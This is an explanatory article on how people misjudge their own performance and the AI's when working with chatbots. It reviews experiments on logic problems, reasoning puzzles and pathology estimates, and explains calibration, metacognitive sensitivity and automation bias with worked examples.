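# Overconfidence in AI-assisted work, and trusting AI more than one's own judgement

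## What does it mean to be overconfident with AI, and how is it measured?

People are overconfident in AI-assisted work when they think it is better than it is. Researchers study this alongside people's misjudgements of how well they could have done without the AI. Both are errors in metacognition, the psychological term for people's assessment of their own thinking.

An analyst who writes a market report with a chatbot might rate it 85 out of 100 and doubt that she could have written anything worth more than 55 on her own. Whether she is overconfident depends on what she is confident about and how a competent reader would rate the report.

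### Three performances

When someone writes a report with a chatbot, the chatbot's own performance is the quality of the report she would have got by pasting in the assignment and handing in the answer unchanged. Their joint performance is the quality of the report they produced together. Her unaided performance is how well she would have done alone, and her belief about it is her self-confidence. She can misjudge each of these three performances separately.

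Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, based their questionnaire on this distinction. Participants worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside them. The researchers asked them how many problems they thought they had solved with the AI, how many they would have solved without it, and how many the AI would have solved alone.

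Researchers can check two of those estimates directly, by marking the joint answers and by running the AI alone on the same problems. The estimate of unaided performance is harder to check, because someone who has just solved a problem with ChatGPT can't then solve it fresh without it. Researchers usually get around this by using a comparison group that works without AI, but that only shows whether people misjudge their unaided performance on average. To find out whether this particular analyst misjudges hers, they have to give her a second, similar task without the chatbot.

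### Confidence, overestimation, calibration, sensitivity

Confidence is how likely a person thinks an answer or piece of work is to be right, usually rated on a scale from 0 to 100. It can be wrong in several ways.

Overestimation is the simplest form of overconfidence, and is measured by how far a person's estimated score exceeds their actual score. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy give the example of a student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. They distinguish this from overplacement, which is wrongly thinking oneself better than other people. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but mistakenly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. So even without AI, a person can be overconfident by one measure and underconfident by another.

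In Moore and Healy's explanation, even people who aren't vain will tend to overestimate their score when they do worse than they expected. After a quiz, a person has only a gut feeling about their score, so it is sensible to combine that feeling with what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected five and got three will, on average, guess something in between, which is too high, while someone who expected five and got nine will guess too low. A chatbot can raise both a person's score and their expectations, and if it raises their expectations more, they will overestimate how well they did.

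Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard formula for the error. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence; in each group, take the difference between the confidence (f) and the share of answers that are right (c), and square it; then average over all N answers, so that a group of n answers counts n times:

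calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n(f − c)²

Zero is perfect.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers commonly measure it by the area under a curve (AUC). To draw the curve, they pick a confidence cut-off, say 80%, and calculate the shares of right and wrong answers that lie above it. They repeat this for every cut-off, plot the pairs of shares, and take the area beneath the line. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than any wrong one, while 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

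### A worked example with ten answers

Suppose the analyst answers ten factual questions with the chatbot's help and gets six right. She is 90% sure of each of her first five answers, and four of them are right. She is 70% sure of each of the other five, and two of them are right.

Her confidence adds up to an expected score of 8 (five times 0.9 plus five times 0.7), so she overestimates her score by 2. Her calibration error is (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.3²) / 10, or 0.05. Pairing each of her six right answers with each of her four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, equally confident in both answers in 10, and more confident in the wrong answer in 2. Counting each tie as half, her AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

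Now leave the ten answers exactly as they are and change only how sure she is of them:

| Confidence in questions 1–5 / 6–10 | Expected score | Overestimation | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 70% | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 80% / 80% | 8 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 80% / 40% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% / 60% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% / 80% | 6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

An analyst who puts 60% on everything has a perfect estimate of her score and perfect calibration, and no idea which four answers to recheck. One who puts 90% on the first five and 70% on the rest is too sure of herself overall but would at least start rechecking in the right place. And the 40% / 80% pattern gets the total exactly right while putting more confidence in the weaker half of the answers. (In real studies the estimate of the total is usually a separate question, and people's answers to it need not equal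 the sum of their confidence ratings.)

Many surveys collect only one overall rating per person. Fleming and Lau point out that a single rating cannot separate a general habit of rating oneself high from a real failure to notice one's mistakes. Researchers need to record confidence and correctness for every answer to distinguish the two.

The AUC also has a weakness, because it depends on how well people do the task. People who are purely guessing can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, however self-aware they are. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) applied the same tests to 17 such measures and found that all were valid, none was perfect, and many depended strongly on task performance. AI changes task performance, so a difference in AUC between people with and without AI may partly reflect the change in their scores.

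Fleming and Lau prefer to measure metacognitive efficiency, which compares the information in a person's confidence ratings with the information in their answers. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. However, Rahnev notes that most measures of metacognition apply only to questions with two options.

Short tests add noise. When Rahnev deliberately corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings, the measures dropped by about one standard deviation of their normal fluctuation with 400 answers, but by only a third of a standard deviation with 50. An AUC from 20 questions is a rough figure for any one person and becomes informative only when averaged over many people.

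### Trust, reliance and the trust gap

Besides judging their own answers, people also form a view of the AI. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that predates chatbots, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, which here means a belief about how good its output is. Reliance is acting on that output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves. Conversely, a tired analyst with a deadline may paste in an AI-written paragraph that she doesn't much believe.

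Trust, like confidence, can be well or badly calibrated. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a machine's real capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

The trust gap is trust in the AI's performance on a task minus self-confidence on the same task. If the analyst thinks the chatbot alone would have earned 80 and she alone 55, her trust gap is 25 points. A large gap can be accurate, since the chatbot may really be 25 points better than she is. If the gap differs from the real difference in performance, she has misjudged the chatbot, herself, or both. There is a separate theory of how trust and self-confidence together drive reliance.

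### Automation bias, cognitive offloading and the Dunning-Kruger effect

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

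Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It is often a good idea, and it involves no error as long as the tool works and the person knows which part they handed over. A chatbot can take on more of the task than a calculator can, including the reasoning, the wording, and the check on both. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

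The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the people with the least skill at a task overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, tested people on humour, grammar and logic. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The gap looks smaller in raw scores. Scientific American reports that on the logic test, the bottom quarter got 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter got 17, while both groups guessed they had got about 14. Kruger and Dunning attributed the effect to a "dual burden", in which the skill people lack is the same skill they would need to notice their mistakes.

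Critics answer that statistical effects alone could produce much of this pattern. Every test score contains some luck, so the lowest scorers include people who had a bad day. Their self-estimates will look too high next to their unluckily low scores, an effect called regression to the mean. People also tend to guess vaguely and a little optimistically, and the same guess will be far too high for weak performers and nearly right for strong ones.

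In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) accounted for luck in test scores by ranking people's skill on one set of puzzles and measuring their self-estimation errors on another. Among 151 students and alumni, poor performers were less confident than good ones, and their metacognitive efficiency was no worse. Differences in scores, rather than in people's insight into their own performance, produced nearly all of the pattern in self-estimation errors.

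Researchers still disagree about the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) applied the statistical models of two earlier studies to 18 ability tests from a British birth cohort and found the effect. One of those earlier studies had suggested that the effect may be mostly an artefact. In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, its defenders reanalysed its data in the way a critic had recommended and again found no effect. The two sides disagree partly because they don't always test the same thing. Adamecz and colleagues ask whether self-ratings track ability less closely among less able people, whereas McIntosh and colleagues ask what makes low scorers overestimate. Low scorers can safely be expected to overestimate their scores, but the evidence that they do so because they lack insight is much weaker.

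The statistical point also applies to AI. If a chatbot lifts weak performers' scores close to those of strong performers, the Dunning-Kruger pattern will shrink because the scores are closer together, whether or not people have become better at judging themselves.

### Overconfident in the result, unsure of oneself

The analyst thinks well of her report and poorly of her own ability. Without AI tools, these two opinions would be hard to reconcile. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) observes that a novice's essay normally reads like one, so novices can roughly judge their own skill from their work. With AI, a novice can hand in an essay that reads like an expert's. They may then credit themselves with its quality, or credit the AI and think no better of themselves than before.

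Suppose an independent expert gives the report she wrote with the chatbot a score of 70, while she gave it 85. Some weeks later she writes a comparable report without the chatbot and expects a 55, but the same expert gives it 65. She overestimated her performance with the chatbot by 15 points and underestimated her performance without it by 10. She can make both errors because they concern different performances. Together, they led her to believe that the chatbot had improved her work by 30 points, when the actual improvement was 5.

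Her doubts about herself could also have been justified. If the report she wrote alone had earned 50, her guess of 55 would have been slightly too high, and she would no longer have made her only real underestimate. She would still have been unsure of herself and still have overrated the joint report by 15 points.

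## Do people overrate how well they do with AI?

In the best-known experiments on this question, people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT thought they had got about 17 out of 20 right, but they had got about 13. People who solved them without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by just as much. So there is good evidence that people overrate how well they do with AI, but much weaker evidence that using AI is the cause.

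Fernandes and colleagues published both experiments in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The detailed figures come from their preprint. Koch, who summarises the journal version, gives the same numbers of participants, the same gain from using ChatGPT (about three points) and the same overestimate (about four points).

### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

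For the first study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited US adults online and analysed the results of 246 of them. Participants had to send at least one message per problem to ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, and could copy the problem and its answer options with one click. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. After the last problem, they estimated how many they had solved correctly with the AI.

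This study had no control group, so the researchers compared its participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues.

| Study 1 | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Earlier sample without AI, actual score | 9.45 |
| Participants with ChatGPT, actual score | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.65 |
| Participants with ChatGPT, estimate of their own score | 16.50 |

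Nobody in the study scored more than 16, so the average guess was higher than the best result.

Most participants scored close to ChatGPT, and 114 of the 246 got 14 or 15. Fernandes and colleagues count the 55% of participants who scored at least 14 as having outperformed ChatGPT, but ChatGPT must also have scored that high in some of its 100 runs. On average, participants would have done slightly better by submitting ChatGPT's answers unchanged.

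On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would score 17.7, a little above their guess for themselves, so they did not seem to think they had improved on it. Some participants must have entered impossible numbers above 20, which inflates that average, but the order is the same in the subgroups whose answers look normal. Participants were right that ChatGPT alone would do slightly better, but they greatly overestimated both scores.

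Participants' estimates of their score hardly changed after they worked through the problems, as Moore and Healy's account would suggest. On average, they predicted that they would solve 15.96 problems with the AI, which was three points too high, and afterwards they estimated that they had solved 16.50.

One reason may be that many participants did little of the reasoning themselves, so they had few chances to notice when something was wrong. The researchers judged from participants' own descriptions that 59% had relied heavily on ChatGPT, copying and pasting without questioning its answers. Another 22% used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% treated it as a partner, using phrases like "we did this". Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear difference between these groups in scores or self-estimates, but this is weak evidence because the group scores in their table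 don't average out to the overall score.

The researchers' university, Aalto University, reported in its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. But the logs contain 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per problem. After the researchers filtered out prompts that closely matched the text of the problems, 3,074 were left. A minority of participants may have sent most of the extra prompts, or people may have pasted the same problem more than once.

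Participants' confidence in individual answers was a weak guide to which ones were right. Their confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. For 36 participants, confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

### People without ChatGPT were just as far out

The second study had its own unaided group. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 more people, and gave half of them ChatGPT. To rule out the possibility that people overestimate because they don't bother to think about it, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates of one's own score. (It was 50 pence, and in the end everyone got it.)

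| Study 2 | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than the unaided group, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher than the unaided group's. As a group, they were about right about how much ChatGPT helped. Their estimates were too high because people overestimate their scores on these problems by about four points even without ChatGPT.

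Fernandes and colleagues mention in the preprint that participants overestimated their performance slightly more without AI, but in the abstract they say only that the second study replicates the first. Aalto University told journalists in its press release that half of the participants had worked without AI, but not that this half had overestimated just as much. A reader of the press release would naturally assume that ChatGPT caused the overestimation.

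The comparison has two problems. The researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group but only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. The unaided group therefore lost many of its least careful members, who might have judged their own performance more or less accurately than the rest. The preprint also reports an average unaided score of 9.71, but its separate averages for people with and without experience of the admission test imply about 9.5. If the lower figure is right, the unaided group overestimated its performance slightly more. Neither problem gives any reason to think that ChatGPT users overestimated their performance by much more than the unaided group did.

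The remaining difference is that people were more confident with ChatGPT, including when they were wrong. Their average confidence in wrong answers was 83, compared with 73 in the unaided group. This makes it harder to decide which answers to recheck, because fewer of the wrong ones will feel doubtful.

Yet ChatGPT raised accuracy by more than it raised confidence, so its users were less overconfident overall. Averaged over right and wrong answers, they were about 85% confident and 67% correct, a gap of 18 points. The unaided group was about 75% confident and 49% correct, a gap of 27. These gaps treat the confidence slider as a percentage, which participants may not have done.

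ChatGPT also did not make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. ChatGPT users had a low AUC of 0.62, but the unaided group's was about the same, at 0.61. The first study reported only on ChatGPT users, so it lacked this comparison.

### Bias and noise

Averages can't show whether weak and strong performers misjudge themselves in the same way. To find out, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that describes each group's self-estimates with two numbers. It starts from a person's hidden skill, θ, which sets their chance of solving a problem:

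chance of a right answer = Φ(θ)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. A skill of 0 becomes 50%, a skill of 1 becomes 84%, and a skill of −1 becomes 16%. The person's belief about their chance follows the same rule, with two distortions:

believed chance of a right answer = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The first distortion, b, is bias. The model adds the same b to everyone's skill, so a positive b means the whole group overestimates its skill. The second, σ, is metacognitive noise. When σ is greater than 1, dividing by it pulls everyone's belief towards 50%, as if people had only a vague idea of their own skill and guessed somewhere in the middle. This raises the self-estimates of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones. Together with a positive bias, it produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern. When σ is 1, only the bias is left.

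The researchers fitted the model with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for b and σ. The model allows for luck in a 20-question test. It also treats a guess of 20 as "20 or more", because even someone very confident can't guess higher.

The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' middle estimates, with 95% intervals. The other three come from putting those estimates into the formula, and show roughly what people would guess if their skill were worth a score of 8, 13 or 16.

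| Group | Bias (b) | Noise (σ) | Guess if worth 8 | Guess if worth 13 | Guess if worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, earlier sample without AI | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) | 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88) | 9.9 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.60) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) | 11.5 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.95) | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) | 12.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
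| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.85) | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) | 12.6 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

In the first study, bias was about twice as large with ChatGPT as in the earlier sample, which looks like strong evidence that AI inflates people's self-estimates. In the second, it was slightly smaller with ChatGPT than without, and the two ranges overlap so much that there may be no difference at all. (The caption of one figure in the preprint describes the ChatGPT group's bias as larger, which contradicts the estimates in the text.)

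The second study was smaller and so less precise, which Fernandes and colleagues suggest is why the two studies disagree, but that can't be the whole explanation. The groups without AI solved the same problems in both studies, yet their biases were 0.23 and 0.75, with intervals far from overlapping. These two groups differ from each other far more than ChatGPT users differ from unaided people in either study. Something other than AI must separate them, perhaps how the researchers recruited or paid them. The doubled bias in the first study may therefore reflect an unusually modest comparison sample, and the second study is the better guide because it recruited both groups together.

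AI may still inflate self-estimates a little. People tend to overestimate themselves less on easier tasks, so overestimation should have shrunk when ChatGPT made this task easier, but it didn't. By the second study's figures, someone whose skill is worth 13 would guess about 15.4 without ChatGPT and 16.3 with it. However, this compares different kinds of people, because only an unusually good reasoner can score 13 unaided, whereas an ordinary one can with ChatGPT. The difference also depends on rough estimates of σ.

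### Does the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that using AI eliminates the Dunning-Kruger effect, because σ was close to 1 in both ChatGPT groups and clearly above 1 in both groups without it. But the effect still appears in the raw scores. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group of ChatGPT users overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring by 1.7. In the second, the difference between the lowest and highest scorers was about half as large with ChatGPT as without (0.73 standard deviations against 1.42).

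Some of the remaining difference in overestimation between low and high scorers comes from the limit on the score. A person who scored 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four points, while a person who scored 8 can overestimate by up to 12. Regression to the mean adds to the difference. The researchers' model handles both problems better than a comparison of raw averages, so their finding that the effect weakened is probably right.

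On the estimates for the second study, the pattern flattened mainly because strong performers overestimated themselves more with ChatGPT. Someone performing at a level of 16 would overestimate by one point without it and by two with it. Someone at a level of 8 would overestimate by about four and a half points either way, so these figures don't show that AI helped weak performers judge themselves more accurately.

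The larger problem is that when everyone uses the same chatbot, their scores may not reflect their own skill. A poor reasoner and a good one who both copy ChatGPT's answers will each score about 14, so the study's model treats them as equally skilled. That is correct for their joint performance with ChatGPT, but the original Dunning-Kruger question was whether people who are bad at something fail to realise it. To answer that for AI users, researchers would have to measure how well each person reasons without AI, which Fernandes and colleagues didn't do. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware, in which case the effect would still exist but be hidden.

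### Is "decoupling" a better description?

Koch argues that it is too crude to say, as people often do, that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. If AI simply made the effect stronger, overestimation should grow most among the weakest users, but Fernandes and colleagues did not find this.

Koch proposes "metacognitive decoupling" instead. The Dunning-Kruger effect relates how good people are to how good they think they are. Koch says that work with AI involves four things: the quality of the output, the person's underlying understanding, their view of their own ability, and their calibration. Decoupling happens when AI improves the output much more than the understanding, people judge themselves by the output, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

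The second study fits the middle part of this well. People's estimates rose by almost exactly as much as their scores, as they would if people were judging the output. The study also fits the last part, but only because Koch allows for calibration that doesn't improve. Koch's diagram of the findings shows AI widening the gap between actual and estimated performance, but in the second study the gap stayed the same.

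The first part of the theory, about understanding, is central, but these experiments can't test it. No one asked the participants to solve further problems without ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether they had learned anything. Koch relies on a school mathematics experiment for evidence about learning. The participants also didn't confuse ChatGPT's ability with their own, since they estimated that they would have solved only 11.6 problems without it.

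So Koch is right that AI doesn't just steepen the Dunning-Kruger curve, but it's less clear that decoupling explains the data. The theory synthesizes other people's research and includes no new experiment. Koch also says outcomes will differ depending on whether people's confidence comes from the AI's fluency or from feedback and their own expertise. That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure where each person's confidence comes from. Koch does make some testable predictions. One is that explanations which only make an answer more fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration.

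### People who say they know a lot about AI

Fernandes and colleagues also gave ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire on their AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second) but didn't score any better.

One of the most prominent findings was that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as the senior researcher Robin Welsch said in Aalto University's press release. The university described the result as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

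Both descriptions are overstated. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Someone whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation above average overestimated by less than one extra problem out of 20. Practical use had no reliable relationship with overestimation in either study, and critical appraisal had a weak one only in the second.

Fernandes and colleagues didn't test anyone's knowledge of AI, but asked participants to rate their own in a questionnaire. A person who rates themselves highly on a questionnaire may also rate themselves highly on a logic test, whatever they know about AI or logic. Participants filled in the questionnaire after estimating their test scores, so those who thought the session had gone well may have rated their AI skills more generously. The researchers point out that self-reported literacy has the same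 weakness as other self-assessments. The finding is a good reason to doubt that people who feel knowledgeable about AI judge their work with it more accurately, but it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident.

### Help with remembering and help with judging

A chatbot that receives a whole problem keeps track of the facts, weighs them and proposes an answer. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) separated these kinds of help by giving people diagnostic decisions to make with different amounts of support for memory and for judgement. In a medical case, for example, a tool might keep the patient's symptoms in view, suggest the diagnosis, or do both.

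People who worked without help estimated their own accuracy best. Those who handed only the judgement to AI became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

This is better evidence than the logic problems that AI can distort people's confidence, and it also shows that the direction of the error can change. That counts against the idea that people simply judge themselves by the output. If they did, the people with the most help should have rated their decisions more highly as the quality improved. Perhaps they didn't feel that the decisions were theirs, or didn't realise how good the support was.

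The two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile. Cheatle and Banks's results imply that handing over both memory and judgement should make people underconfident. Pasting a logic problem into ChatGPT seems to hand over both, yet ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by nearly four points. The experiments used different tasks and tools, and confidence clearly depends on more than what people hand over.

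### What changes with better models

GPT-4o got about 68% of the logic problems right, and newer models do far better. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each got 98% of the logical reasoning questions right, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, made no mistakes on the whole test.

Someone who pasted 20 problems of this kind into one of these models and copied the answers would probably score 19 or 20. If they still thought they had scored 17, they would be underestimating their result. Whether people overrate their work with AI depends partly on how good the AI is compared with its reputation. The four-point error comes from one model and one set of problems, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed feature of human psychology.

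There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model yet. The closest experiment used ChatGPT-5 but measured different things. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten admission-test questions each, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by copying it every time. People who also saw the AI's explanation got 72.5%, and were the only group to beat the AI. So people often do worse than the AI alone, as participants did with GPT-4o, but not always. Cohen and colleagues asked participants about trust, clarity and understanding, so it is unclear whether they overrated their own scores.

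In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, but their confidence hardly changed (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). Their confidence rose, to 3.81, only when they saw an explanation or a heatmap of the image, and their accuracy didn't change at that stage. The sample and the rise were both small, but the result suggests that getting an answer from an AI doesn't necessarily make people more confident. ChatGPT normally gives an answer and an explanation together, so the logic experiments couldn't separate their effects.

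People don't always overestimate how well they do. In a learning experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), every group underestimated its test score on average, with or without AI. Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also underestimated themselves. They predicted that they would get about 37% of a test right and got 51%. Having had access to AI made almost no difference to their predictions.

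Access to AI changed how much students thought AI affected their scores. The control group predicted that AI would add 25.5 percentage points to their own scores, when the real effect was 3.9. The group with access to AI, most of whom had used it, predicted 3.0.

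## What happens to confidence when the AI is wrong?

People become more confident when they use AI, about as much when the AI is wrong as when it is right. This is hard to study with an ordinary chatbot, because the questions it gets wrong tend to be hard ones that people might also get wrong alone. To avoid this problem, one research team made a chatbot right or wrong at random, and another chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong.

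### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

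Participants with AI had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey and could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the current puzzle, instructions hidden from them made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. They could have caught the wrong answers with a little checking, as Shaw pointed out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026).

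The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

| First experiment | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time, so they caught some of its mistakes, but not many.

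The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own. The unaided group got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If people who didn't consult the chatbot on a puzzle did as well as the unaided group, those who consulted it and were given a wrong answer must have solved only about 19% of the puzzles to bring the overall figure down to 31.5%. On this rough estimate, bad advice raised their error rate from 54% to 81%, and they would have made two-thirds of those errors anyway.

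### How much of the extra confidence was earned?

After the last puzzle, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it.

Part of that rise in confidence was justified. If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, its users solved about 51% on average (halfway between 71.0% and 31.5%), 5 points more than the unaided group. Their confidence rose by about 12 points, so a little under half of the rise matched a real improvement. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26.

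In their third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every answer, because a single rating at the end can't show how confident people were in the answers that the chatbot got wrong. Participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which they had to solve alone.

| Third experiment | Right answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The one puzzle without a chatbot | about 53% | 77.5 |
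| Chatbot available and right | 74.4% | about 82 |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 37.7% | about 82 |

Confidence averaged 82.2 over all the puzzles with a chatbot, and did not differ significantly whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Again assuming an even split, average accuracy rose by about 3 points and average confidence by about 5, so people were hardly more overconfident overall. But they were about 8 points too confident when the chatbot was right and 44 points too confident when it was wrong.

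People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident. Answers given with 10 points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right, the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance. All these figures include puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot, so they may understate how much consulting it raises confidence.

### Time pressure

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 people a 30-second limit on each puzzle. They expected people in a hurry to rely more on the chatbot.

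Unaided accuracy fell from 47% to 33% under the time limit, but people didn't consult the chatbot more (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit) and weren't more likely to follow it when it was wrong (72%, compared with 75%). They were, however, less able to find the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at the cases in which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, the share who rejected its answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6%, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. The researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of those people may have run out of time.

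In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives the average size of these errors as 28 percentage points with a time limit and 19 without one.

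The experts felt about as sure when they were in a hurry as when they weren't. In a companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without a time limit and 3.63 with one. With the time limit, their reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely.

The 7% among pathologists and the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment measure different things. The 7% is a share of all the experts' assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the 80% is a share of only the cases where people consulted a chatbot and it was wrong. Wrong advice in that experiment lowered accuracy by 14 points on half of the puzzles, which is also a net loss of about 7% of all puzzles.

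### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20 more, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

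| Third experiment, right answers | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Yet rewards and feedback helped people most when they had no chatbot. Wrong advice therefore cost the careful participants about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. They resisted it more often, but they also had more right answers to lose. (The unaided figures are less certain, because they come from one puzzle per person.)

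Shaw and Nave combined the rewards with feedback, so their results don't show which of the two worked. Feedback may have mattered more because it quickly revealed that the chatbot was unreliable. In ordinary use, people seldom find this out so fast. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested bonuses on 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested figures for companies' carbon emissions. The bonuses had no consistent effect on performance. But participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct every error they flagged. People may let an error pass because disagreeing with the AI is more work.

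### Who follows wrong advice?

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, among people who consulted the chatbot, those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

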